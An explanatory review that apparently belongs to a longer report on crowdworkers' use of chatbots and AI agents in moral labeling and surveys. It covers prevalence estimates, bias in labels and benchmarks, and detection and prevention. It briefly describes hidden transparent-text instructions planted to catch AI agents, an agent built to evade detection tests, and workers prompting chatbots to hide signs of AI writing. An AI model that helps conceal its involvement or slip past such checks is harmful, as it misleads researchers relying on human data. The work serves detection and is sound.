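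Asking for predictions also adds work to every item. Some moral datasets already include a similar question. For example, Ziems and colleagues asked what percentage of people worldwide would agree with each rule. The Bayesian truth serum would need each annotator's own verdict and a prediction about the other annotators rather than people worldwide.

### Making careful answers easier

Task design can also reduce carelessness. Hauser and colleagues advise against making surveys longer or more tedious than necessary and warn researchers not to expect good data from people they underpay. Their own study paid $1.25 for an expected 12 minutes, or $6.25 an hour. The approved workers did well at that rate, but the study didn't vary the pay, so it can't show the effect of higher pay.

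Short batches are easy to arrange. In the kidney study, most people spent less than ten minutes choosing in a session of 60 pairs. Because people drop out of repeated sessions, several short batches of different items, each with its own annotators, may suit a dataset better. However, short batches give a team less information about each annotator, which weakens the statistical checks.

Asking about fewer categories at a time also reduces the effort per answer. A worker on the Moral Integrity Corpus wrote a rule, rated it on three scales, compared it with six moral foundations and rewrote the chatbot's reply. A coder who looks only for purity has one definition to remember and less reason to pick the first category that seems to fit. But covering six foundations this way takes six readings of each text, and a coder who expects purity may start to see it in texts where it is absent.

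A "cannot decide" option lets annotators report that they are torn or that the item leaves out something they need. Without it, their guesses look like verdicts. But people who want to finish quickly may choose "cannot decide" for everything. A team can discourage this by asking for a brief explanation, as long as it sometimes asks for one after "wrong" and "not wrong" as well. If only undecided annotators had to explain their answers, some would pick a verdict to avoid writing.

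## How often crowdworkers use language models

A crowdworker who pastes every item into a chatbot will pass most attention checks, because the chatbot processes every word. Estimates of how common this is range from 1% to 84%. They vary so much mainly because researchers studied different tasks on different platforms, and because some counted workers while others counted submissions. A *submission* is one worker's completed study, which may contain a single question or a hundred items.

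### Summaries written in 2023

Around the start of June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarize medical research abstracts in about 100 words. They adapted the task from a 2019 study of how information gets lost in retelling, so they already had 128 summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The new round produced 46 usable summaries from 44 workers.

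General-purpose detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. So the researchers trained their own classifier on the old human summaries, the 16 original abstracts, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions. The classifier was right 99% of the time on texts held back from training, and 97% of the time when the test summaries came from abstracts that weren't in its training data.

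The classifier gives each summary a probability of being model-written, so the estimate depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it flagged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46% (95% confidence interval 31 to 61%). With a threshold of 98%, it flagged 15, or 33% (20 to 45%).

The researchers also compared the classifier's results with logs of keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier hadn't used. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. Pasting alone is weak evidence of language model use, because many workers copied passages from the abstract and rearranged them. But 13 of the summaries with pasted text had little text in common with the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of those at the stricter threshold. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed entirely in the text box, but five is too few to show much. A classifier that wrongly flagged 30%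 of human summaries would still flag none of the five about 17% of the time.

The 99% accuracy may also not apply to the new summaries. It was measured on human texts written in 2019 and unedited ChatGPT output, while workers in 2023 could have used a different prompt or edited ChatGPT's output.

The choice of task limits the result more than these technical doubts do. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarizing partly because it is laborious for people and easy for language models, and they say it is unclear how far the result extends to other tasks. The study is good evidence that many workers on one platform used a model when it saved them several minutes of writing. But nobody in the study made a moral judgment, so it provides little evidence of how many would use a model to choose between "wrong" and "not wrong".

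Four to six weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of task to 161 workers on Prolific. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimates that 33 to 35% of those summaries were model-written, depending on how the classifier's errors were corrected for. In a further experiment, asking workers not to use models and adding technical obstacles reduced model use but did not end it. Prolific usually provides better data than Mechanical Turk, so the similar result suggests that the task mattered more than the platform, at least in 2023.

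### Chat histories from 408 workers

Sehgal and colleagues looked at what workers had asked ChatGPT, rather than using a classifier to infer where a text came from. They recontacted Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week and had donated their chat histories to an earlier study, and asked for their Prolific records. The 408 workers in the final analysis had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of about 1,750 each.

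The researchers first found 12,564 submissions (1.76%) during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. Many of the messages had nothing to do with the study, so the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to identify exchanges in which ChatGPT had supplied content that could answer any part of the study's questions. They didn't count polishing or translating an answer the worker had already written. This left 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.32%).

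The lead author checked 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model's judgment on 88 of them (kappa = 0.76). Errors in these judgments can't change the conclusion much, because the rate would be only 1.76% even if ChatGPT had helped with every submission that overlapped with a message.

Yet 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The two figures are compatible because these workers made so many submissions. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of using ChatGPT on each submission would have an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 submissions. Only 13.5% of the workers used it on 2% or more of their submissions.

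A few workers also accounted for most of the ChatGPT use. The 21 workers with the most assisted submissions, 5% of the sample, produced 64% of the total. They averaged about 217 each, while the other workers averaged fewer than seven. Without those 21, the overall rate would fall to 0.40%. Even they seem to have used ChatGPT on only about one in 18 of their submissions.

Workers who used ChatGPT often still did most of the submission themselves. In 40% of assisted submissions, the worker had a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time the worker spent on the study. In a moral labeling task with 60 items, such a submission might contain a few answers from the model and dozens from the worker.

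Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in use over the three years, even though chatbots improved greatly in that time. They also found no sign that workers lost money by using ChatGPT. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. Of the assisted submissions with a payment decision, 60 came from studies whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60.

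The 1% figure could be too low, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. Any deleted chats would be missing too. However, workers would have needed to use the unseen services eight times as often as ChatGPT to bring the rate to 9%. The figure could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly. In a separate sample, about 63% of Prolific workers said they did. If the rest never used a model on a study, the overall rate would be about 0.6%.

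Selection is harder to judge. Of 2,884 people who met the earlier study's requirements, only 767 finished it and donated their chats, and people who relied on ChatGPT for paid studies had a reason not to donate. Sehgal and colleagues compared the donors who later shared their Prolific records with those who didn't, and found that both used ChatGPT about equally often. This is some evidence against selection at the later stage, but the comparison doesn't cover the people who never donated.

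Finally, the histories include ChatGPT's answers but not the workers' submissions, so some workers may have read its answer and then given their own. All of the evidence comes from Prolific, so the 1% may not apply to other platforms.

### What workers say about themselves

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. Because people may not want to admit this, the researchers asked most of the sample indirectly, using a *list experiment*. Respondents see a list of statements and report only how many are true of them. Only some lists include the sensitive statement. If the average count is 1.20 without it and 1.34 with it, about 14% of people must have counted it, although nobody can tell which ones. The survey's indirect estimate was 14.2%.

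Both figures are far below the 68% from the chat histories. Someone who asked ChatGPT for help twice in a thousand studies may have forgotten, or may not think of it as AI helping to complete a study. This is likelier than embarrassment to be the main reason, since hiding individual answers hardly raised the figure. The donors may also have been unusually heavy users of ChatGPT. The broader sample can't easily explain the gap, because if 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of those have used it on a study, then at least 43% of all workers have.

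Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero got a higher figure when they asked about 800 Prolific users a similar question. About a third said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). About a quarter said they used them sometimes, and fewer than 10% said very frequently. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

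An earlier survey found a higher rate, which is odd because it asked about a narrower behavior. The question format may partly explain the difference, because choosing "sometimes" from a scale is easier than answering "yes" to a question that sounds like an accusation. The samples also differed, and workers may have become more cautious as platforms began to police AI use. Neither survey measured how much of the data came from models. The third who said yes includes both workers who once asked ChatGPT to tidy up a paragraph and workers who use it every day.

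Self-reports about a specific task can be unreliable too. In the Prolific experiment by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 31 workers showed strict behavioral signs of using a language model, but only 11 of them admitted it.

### Pasting and keystrokes

Several teams have looked for answers that the participant couldn't have typed. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in three studies between May and July 2025. They flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer, then compared the keystrokes with the final text by hand. About 9% submitted text they had apparently not typed, despite measures to deter this. Keystrokes can't show where the text came from, so the 9% may include people who copied from a website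 or had somebody else answer.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared the two main platforms. In July and August 2025, they gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all in the United States and with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk workers.

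The samples were small, so the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be from 2 to 19%. One of 50 participants was flagged in a ten-minute version of the survey, and none were flagged in a version that asked people not to use AI. These results suggest that asking can work, but Asher, Gold and colleagues still found a rate of 9% after trying to deter participants from using AI.

Sampling error can't explain the gap between the platforms. But 84% may not be the share of independent Mechanical Turk workers who used a model. About 41% of the responses there came from closely related internet addresses, so a few people or groups may have been running many accounts. Xu and Malkin also point out that some workers who admitted using AI may have been clicking at random, although most of those who admitted it also had suspicious pasting patterns.

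Counting every copy or paste gives much higher figures. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Xu and Malkin treat this as an upper limit, since people also copy phrases to look them up or paste answers they wrote elsewhere. In their own data, nearly a third of participants copied or pasted at least once, and the handful they flagged can't include most of the Prolific participants who did so.

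### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Platform and task | Unit and method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | Summaries flagged by a classifier | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro, Cozzolino and colleagues | Prolific, summaries | Summaries, estimated with a classifier | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, in Zulkey | Prolific, open-ended questions | Workers who say they have ever used a model | About a third |
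| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | Prolific, any study | Workers who say they have ever used AI | 11–14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Prolific, any study | Weekly ChatGPT users who ever had its help | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Prolific, any study | Submissions with ChatGPT's help | 1.00% |
| Asher, Gold and colleagues | Prolific, three studies | Participants with text they apparently didn't type | About 9% |
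| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, five-minute survey | Participants flagged by pasting or self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, same survey | Participants flagged by pasting or self-report | 84% |

The choice to count workers or submissions explains the widest gap within a single study, between 68% of workers and 1% of submissions. It doesn't explain why about 9% of participants in some Prolific studies seem to have used a model, since each of those participants also made one submission.

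The task probably explains much of that difference. Sehgal and colleagues counted every kind of study, including many in which a chatbot would save no time. Free-form writing was part of 57.5% of the assisted submissions, or about 0.57% of all submissions. If only a tenth of Prolific studies ask for substantial writing, and all this help occurred in those studies, the rate there would be 5.7%, fairly close to what the keystroke studies found. Summaries take more effort than a few survey answers, so a rate of one third for summaries is also consistent with 1% overall. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, similarly finds that reported use approaches a third in text-heavy crowdwork.

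Model use differed little between platforms in the 2023 summaries but greatly in the 2025 drone survey. It may have become much more common on Mechanical Turk in those two years, or the careful workers may have left. The two comparisons used different tasks and methods, so they can't show which.

### Software that completes whole surveys

These estimates all concern people who get help from a model, but an *AI agent* can also open a survey in a browser and complete it without anyone reading the questions. Gordon and colleagues found agents in 11 to 16% of Mechanical Turk surveys and at most 1% elsewhere, relying mainly on an automated check of the respondent's browser environment. According to Retraction Watch, the check caught all 125 test surveys that five AI systems completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. These tests show that the check works on common agents,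 but it could still miss one designed to evade it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, got higher figures. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed but people rarely did. One test was for unnatural typing patterns, and another used instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Across seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a Mechanical Turk sample.

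The 6% failure rate on Prolific was not statistically different from the 2.4% rate among people who took the survey in person. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, therefore overstate the case for Prolific when they interpret the results as significant penetration by AI agents on every platform. If 2.4% of genuine respondents fail a test and every agent does, agents would make up about 4% of the Prolific sample and 40% of the Mechanical Turk one. Even these figures may be too high, because unsupervised people at home can paste text or look up answers, which Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn could make them fail.

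The figures could instead be too low if some agents passed every test. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests, and it was never caught. But the agent cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1, so they doubt that many people are using agents like it.

The Mechanical Turk estimates of 11 to 16%, 41% and 84% measure increasingly broad behavior, so they are compatible. Gordon and colleagues looked for automated software, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also caught some people who behaved like software, and Xu and Malkin included anybody who seemed to paste in a chatbot's answers. All three found Mechanical Turk much worse than Prolific. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026, so its problems mostly affect data that teams have already collected.

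### The dispute over the threat

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed his attention checks. He described language models as a potential existential threat to online survey research. He and Samuel Frederick then audited one platform by examining typing speed and pasting. Sehgal and colleagues cite a rate of 4.4% from this work.

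*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that Westwood treats different behaviors as one threat. A person may ask a chatbot for help with an answer, or give an agent a survey link and let it finish, but neither shows that agents can run platform accounts by themselves for months, building a credible history while the platform monitors their devices and behavior. It also criticizes Westwood for withholding his code, and Westwood and Frederick for not publishing their questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis. The journal that had published Westwood's papers rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

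The distinction between these behaviors is valid regardless of who makes it, and the estimates from Mechanical Turk show how much it matters. Without published methods, nobody can tell whether 4.4% is too high or too low. Rothschild and colleagues argue less convincingly that the rate is probably inflated because a typical researcher would use established methods to prevent and detect AI help. Asher, Gold and colleagues used deterrents and still found twice that rate.

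Similar doubts apply to other signs of agents. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested in 2026 that patterns in response times pointed to bots in one of their Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept that a critic showed these patterns can't establish the presence of bots, but they still consider online behavioral studies vulnerable.

Sehgal and colleagues conclude that AI help does not currently pose an existential threat to online research. Their evidence supports this for Prolific as a whole. The average rate of AI help across 127,000 studies was low, but a particular dataset could have a higher rate, especially if the task required a lot of writing or the workers came from Mechanical Turk.

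### How far the estimates apply to moral labels

None of these studies counted model answers in a moral labeling project. The closest evidence is one question in the survey by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, which asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed, where higher means more ethical. Suspected AI responses can therefore move the average answer to a moral question. But people who send an agent to do their surveys may sincerely think it is fine, so the gap doesn't show what a model would say about other moral issues. It also doesn't show how often people use models on moral items.

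The chat histories are better evidence that crowdworkers use language models for moral verdicts too. Of the assisted submissions, 55% involved a subjective or personal answer, which includes attitudes, evaluations and annotation, and 53% involved a bounded response, such as a choice or a rating. A verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong" is both subjective and bounded. The two percentages imply that at least 8% of assisted submissions contained both kinds of answer, though not necessarily in reply to the same question.

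These percentages are shares of the assisted submissions, not of all submissions. Workers used ChatGPT for a bounded response in about 0.5% of all submissions. Among submissions to studies with bounded questions, the rate is also about 0.5% if nearly every study has one, and about 1% if only half do. Either way, the chat histories suggest that few moral verdicts from Prolific come from models.

Workers also have less reason to use a chatbot for verdicts than for writing. Reading the wallet item and clicking "wrong" takes a few seconds, while copying it into another window and reading the reply takes longer. A chatbot can save time when the scenario is long or when a worker can paste a page of 30 items all at once. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in longer submissions. An agent that reads the page directly removes the need to copy anything.

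Crowdworkers are more likely to use language models when they write free-text moral rules or pairs of scenarios for a dataset like ETHICS, because these tasks are much like the text tasks on which researchers found high rates of use. A team collecting such material today couldn't assume that the 1% average applies.

Coding tasks probably fall in between. Coders answer with a click, but they have to learn definitions and apply them to unclear texts. According to Zulkey, many of the people Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed said they turned to AI when they found instructions unclear. A coder who can't decide whether a comment about abortion appeals to equality or purity might do the same.

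Participants who use a model for written answers may still answer multiple-choice questions without its help. In the drone survey, 67% of the participants flagged for model use answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. The researchers suspect that some participants pasted in model answers to the open-ended questions and clicked through the rest at random. In a moral dataset that asks for a verdict and a reason, an annotator could click a verdict carelessly and paste in a reason written by a chatbot.

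In June 2026, HuffPost Greece relayed *New Scientist* interviews with people who do similar work for AI companies. Contractors pay these workers to converse with AI models and test them. One, using the name Alice, said every company she had worked for had clear rules about using AI, but that she didn't think they could stop it. She tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, and says only the most careless people get caught. A man called Bob had broken the rules himself before his employer promoted him to catch others. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took at random.

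A third worker, Carol, began by asking a model to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. She then found it easier to put everything through a model, and now uses one to help write scenarios and another to produce the accompanying files. These anecdotes from three anonymous people can't show how common the practice is, but they suggest that strict quality rules can lead anxious workers to use a chatbot, and that workers who start by having it check their answers can end up having it supply them.

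The effect on a dataset also depends on how many people label each item. If five workers judge each item and models supply a random 1% of the answers, about 5% of items will have at least one model answer, and almost none will have three or more. If models supply 9% of the answers, 38% of items will have at least one and 0.6% will have three or more. If they supply a third, 87% will have at least one and 21% will have three or more, which is a majority.

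In a real dataset, model answers won't be spread so evenly, because a few workers account for most of the model use and a few often do most of the labeling. A team of five recruited at random from a pool like the 408 ChatGPT users would have a 23% chance of including at least one of the 21 heaviest users. A team of 50 would have a 93% chance, but each person would do a smaller share of the work. A small team's labels could therefore include no model answers, or thousands from one person.

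## What undisclosed model answers do to moral labels, and how they are detected

When workers paste items into a chatbot, agreement can rise while the share of human judgments falls, because answers from one language model resemble each other. Workers who toss a coin also leave out their own judgment, but their answers are independent of each other, so they reduce agreement and pull the answers toward an even split.

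### How copied answers raise agreement

Suppose 60% of people would call an action wrong. Two people chosen at random then agree about it 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If a share s of annotators submit the answer of a model that always calls the action wrong, the observed share of "wrong" is

0.6(1 − s) + s

The table shows the result for three values of s, along with the chance that the item would pass the four-of-five rule from ETHICS.

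| Share of model answers | Answers of "wrong" | Two annotators agree | Chance of passing the four-of-five rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 52% | 42% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 52.2% | 43% |
| 20% | 68% | 56.5% | 53% |
| 46% | 78.4% | 66.1% | 71% |

The 1% rate comes from the Prolific chat histories, and 46% is the highest estimate for the 2023 summaries. In the last row, just over half of the answers come from people, yet the item looks less contested than it is. A filter meant to remove contested items would keep most items like this one. If the same 46% of answers had been coin tosses, agreement would have fallen to 50.6%.

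If the model's answer is "not wrong", a 20% share of model answers is enough to flip the majority, because only 48% of all answers are then "wrong". Agreement drops slightly, to 50.1%, which is too small a change to alert the team. A 1% share would lower "wrong" only from 60% to 59.4%, and a change that small could flip the majority only if people were almost evenly divided.

The effect on kappa depends on how much people agree to begin with. Suppose that half of people's majority verdicts are "wrong", that half of the model's answers are too, and that the two are unrelated. Then

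observed kappa = (1 − s)² × kappa of the considered answers + s²

The first part is the same as for coin flips. The second comes from pairs of annotators who both copied the model. If people split 60 to 40 on every item, kappa is 0.04 without copying, 0.07 with 20% copying and 0.22 with 46%. If people agree strongly, with a kappa of 0.80, 20% copying lowers it to 0.55. Many of a real model's verdicts match people's, so a drop is less likely. Copying is therefore most likely to inflate agreement on contested moral items, where a team most needs to know that people disagree.

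### Evidence that assisted answers are alike

Xu and Malkin's drone survey included an open-ended question about how drone operators should handle people's data. Xu and Malkin converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and compared the answers within each group. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, answers from participants flagged for model use had an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the rest. The flagged answers were longer (a median of 31 words against 12) and covered more themes (four against one). But only 11% of them included the simple request that the operator delete the person's data, compared with 30% of the human answers.

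The survey also asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 named a scientist. That group mostly chose relatives, friends, or performers such as Taylor Swift.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* found a similar pattern in summaries. Pairs of summaries of the same abstract had a wording overlap score of 45.6% when the study's classifier labeled them model-written and 27.1% when it labeled them human. Part of this gap could come from the classifier, which looks for text that resembles typical ChatGPT output and so tends to select summaries that resemble each other. Xu and Malkin's result doesn't have this problem, because they identified model users by pasting and self-reports instead of by wording.

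Another weakness of Xu and Malkin's comparison is that the two groups came mostly from different platforms. About 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and about 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific, so some of the differences between the groups may be differences between the platforms. This matters most for the multiple-choice questions, where flagged participants gave significantly different answers to six out of nine. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. These answers could also reflect the opinions of language models, or the random clicking that Xu and Malkin suspected.

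### How far models' verdicts differ from people's

If model answers had the same distribution as people's, they would leave the average verdict unchanged. In general, they shift it by

s × (model's rate − people's rate)

where the rates are the shares of "wrong" among model answers and among people's own answers. The damage depends on the gap between the two as well as on s.

The gap is often small on clear-cut items, as it was for GPT-4o on the filtered utilitarian items in JETHICS, but it can be larger on divisive topics. Veselovsky and colleagues cite research in which language models' multiple-choice answers were closer to the opinions of liberal and wealthy people and favored protecting the environment. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites a finding that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 skewed their answers toward socially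 desirable traits when they inferred they were being evaluated. On an item that asks whether the annotator would keep the cash from the wallet, this skew would make temptation look rarer than it is.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues compared models with people on labels closer to moral ones. They used 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and 10,461 items in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. On the replies, GPT-4's choices were more closely related to an expert's choices than two experts' choices were to each other. But among items to which GPT-4 had given the same answer, the two experts' choices were more closely related. People therefore shared some judgments that GPT-4 didn't reproduce, and the same was true of every model tested on these datasets. When workers copy a model, the dataset loses those shared judgments,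 even if the model agrees with the average person quite well.

Suspected AI responses also raised the average rating on a question Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked about the ethics of using AI to complete surveys. The average was 2.33 in the Mechanical Turk sample and 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. When the researchers removed the 41% of Mechanical Turk responses that failed their AI tests, that sample's average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. About 60 responses remained, so the significance test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

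### Published estimates of the bias

Sehgal and colleagues discuss two simulations of how much AI assistance distorts results. In the one by Asher, Gold and colleagues, an experiment's effect fell from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) when 10% of participants used AI assistance.

If a tenth of participants use a model and their answers show no effect at all, an experimenter testing whether the wallet makes people judge more harshly than the loose penny would underestimate the difference by a tenth. Detecting the smaller effect as reliably would take about 23% more participants. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a figure of up to 30%, perhaps because the flagged participants also scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, which would widen the spread. If the model instead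 distinguished the wallet from the penny twice as sharply as people do, 10% assistance would raise the effect from 0.40 to 0.44.

The other estimate comes from Westwood and Frederick, who projected that 4.4% assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. By the formula above, the assisted answers would have to differ from the others by about 52 points. A gap that large is possible when people are divided and the model always gives the same answer. On the 60% item, a model that always answered "not wrong" would shift the result by 2.6 points, so the projected 2.3 points is close to the most that 4.4% assistance could shift that item. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick didn't publish the methods behind the 4.4% rate.

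Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the size and direction of the bias depend on the task. They also note that the 1% rate they observed is less than a quarter of the rate in either simulation. Under the same assumptions, a 1% rate would reduce the 0.40 effect to 0.396 and inflate the other result by half a point. Most moral datasets have larger sources of error than that, unless their tasks or platforms attract much more model use.

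### Testing a model on answers that a model wrote

Labels that workers copied from a model can also distort tests of AI systems. If the tested model is similar to the one the workers used, part of its score comes from matching that model's answers rather than human judgments.

Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every item in a test, and each label is the majority answer of five annotators. The tested model sides with the more popular answer on half of the items, so its verdicts are no better than guesses about public opinion. With human labels, it scores 50%. If annotators take a share of their answers from the same model, its score rises:

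| Share of answers copied from the tested model | Its score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 46% | 87% |

An equally uninformed second model whose verdicts are unrelated to the first's would still score 50% in every row. A developer comparing the two would conclude that the first understands human morality much better.

Comparing the model's score with an estimated ceiling wouldn't expose the copied answers, because the team has to estimate the ceiling from the same votes. With honest labels, even the oracle of Lourie and colleagues, which has access to the whole population's split, would match only 68% of them, so a score of 87% should be impossible. The copied votes would raise the estimated ceiling to 87% as well, and the model would appear to have reached the best possible score.

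These are calculated figures for a test containing only contested items. On clear-cut items, the model would usually have matched the human label anyway, so copying adds little to its score. The risk is greatest for tests built since ChatGPT came out that cover contested questions, particularly if developers train their next model on the same labels.

### An experiment in preventing model use

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that models wrote about a third of Prolific workers' summaries, then tested ways to reduce this. In late July 2023, they paid 720 Prolific workers £10 an hour to do the same summarizing task, randomly assigning each to one of nine versions.

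The versions combined three kinds of request with three kinds of obstacle. Some workers received no request about AI. Others received an indirect one, which asked them to summarize the abstract in their own words. A third group received a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. As for obstacles, some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image that they couldn't copy as text, and some couldn't copy or paste on the page. The preprint of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* gives the classifier's estimate of model use in each version:

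| | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request or an obstacle alone reduced the estimate by only about four to six percentage points. Combining the two reduced it from 27.6% to about 16%, a drop of roughly two-fifths. Each version had only about 80 workers, so small differences between versions could be due to chance. When the researchers analyzed all nine versions together, they found significant effects for the direct request and both obstacles, but not for the indirect request.

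With no obstacle, the direct request reduced the share of workers who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate of AI use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request seems to have discouraged workers from admitting AI use more than it discouraged the use itself, even though the researchers promised to pay them regardless. The true reduction in use may be somewhat larger than the classifier's estimates show, because any human summaries misclassified as model-written would raise the estimate in every version.

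Prevention also had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the keywords that carried an abstract's essential information, perhaps because they avoided reusing its phrases. Disabling pasting made the remaining model use harder to detect, because pasting was one of its best signs.

Xu and Malkin got worse results when they disabled copying and pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk workers. At least 27.5% still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% of the responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" in reply to one about data policies. When they could no longer paste, some workers apparently switched to careless answers rather than thoughtful ones.

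Disabling pasting does not by itself stop workers from using a chatbot for moral verdicts, because they only have to click an answer. Preventing copying could help, since most of the effort is in copying the item into the chatbot. But many chatbots now accept images, so showing the scenario as an image is probably a weaker obstacle than in July 2023.

### What researchers notice

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen model use in their data. This figure does not measure how many answers were affected. Among those with more than five years of experience, the share was 60%, but they had run more studies and may also have been better at spotting model use. Researchers who had seen the problem may have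 been more willing to take part, while others may have missed it in their own data.

The 44 respondents most often identified suspected model answers by a writing style that seemed typical of AI and by unusually fast answers, each mentioned by 64%. Almost a third had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Only five had used an automated detector. 57% excluded the suspected answers, but 14% included them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, which didn't prohibit it.

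### Detecting model use from text

A text classifier can be useful for estimating how common model use is and still be a poor basis for accusing individual workers. Suppose a classifier catches 97% of model-written answers and wrongly flags 3% of human-written ones. If a third of all answers are model-written, about 94% of the flagged answers will be model-written. If only 1% of all answers are model-written, about 25% of the flagged answers will be, so about three in four accusations would be wrong.

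In the prevention experiment, the researchers' classifier and GPTZero disagreed on about 15% of the summaries. Those summaries were around 100 words long, whereas a free-text moral rule may have only ten. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that detectors do much worse on paraphrased or unfamiliar kinds of text, and that text written partly by a person and partly by a model is even harder to classify.

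Human readers detected AI-written answers fairly well in the drone survey. Two raters judged the answers without relying on the paste records, and 80% of the participants they suspected were also flagged by pasting or self-report. But the raters judged 11 flagged participants genuine and suspected six who hadn't been flagged by either measure. Xu and Malkin think the raters succeeded largely because workers weren't trying to hide their use of AI, so this method may not keep working.

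### Typing, pasting and timing

Records of what participants do on the survey page can reveal model use regardless of an answer's style. One participant in the drone survey pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website, and deleted those words before submitting. The submitted text alone would not have revealed this. Paste records miss people who type out a model's answer, and they can wrongly implicate people who write their own answers in another program and paste them in.

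Other records are weaker evidence of model use. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This classified 80% of participants correctly, compared with about 77% if everyone had been treated as genuine. Flagged and unflagged participants made nearly the same number of mouse clicks.

Speed is also an unreliable sign of AI use, although many researchers use it. Workers who admitted using AI for the summaries took 22% less time than the others. In the drone survey, flagged participants took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Automated respondents can also pass standard quality checks.

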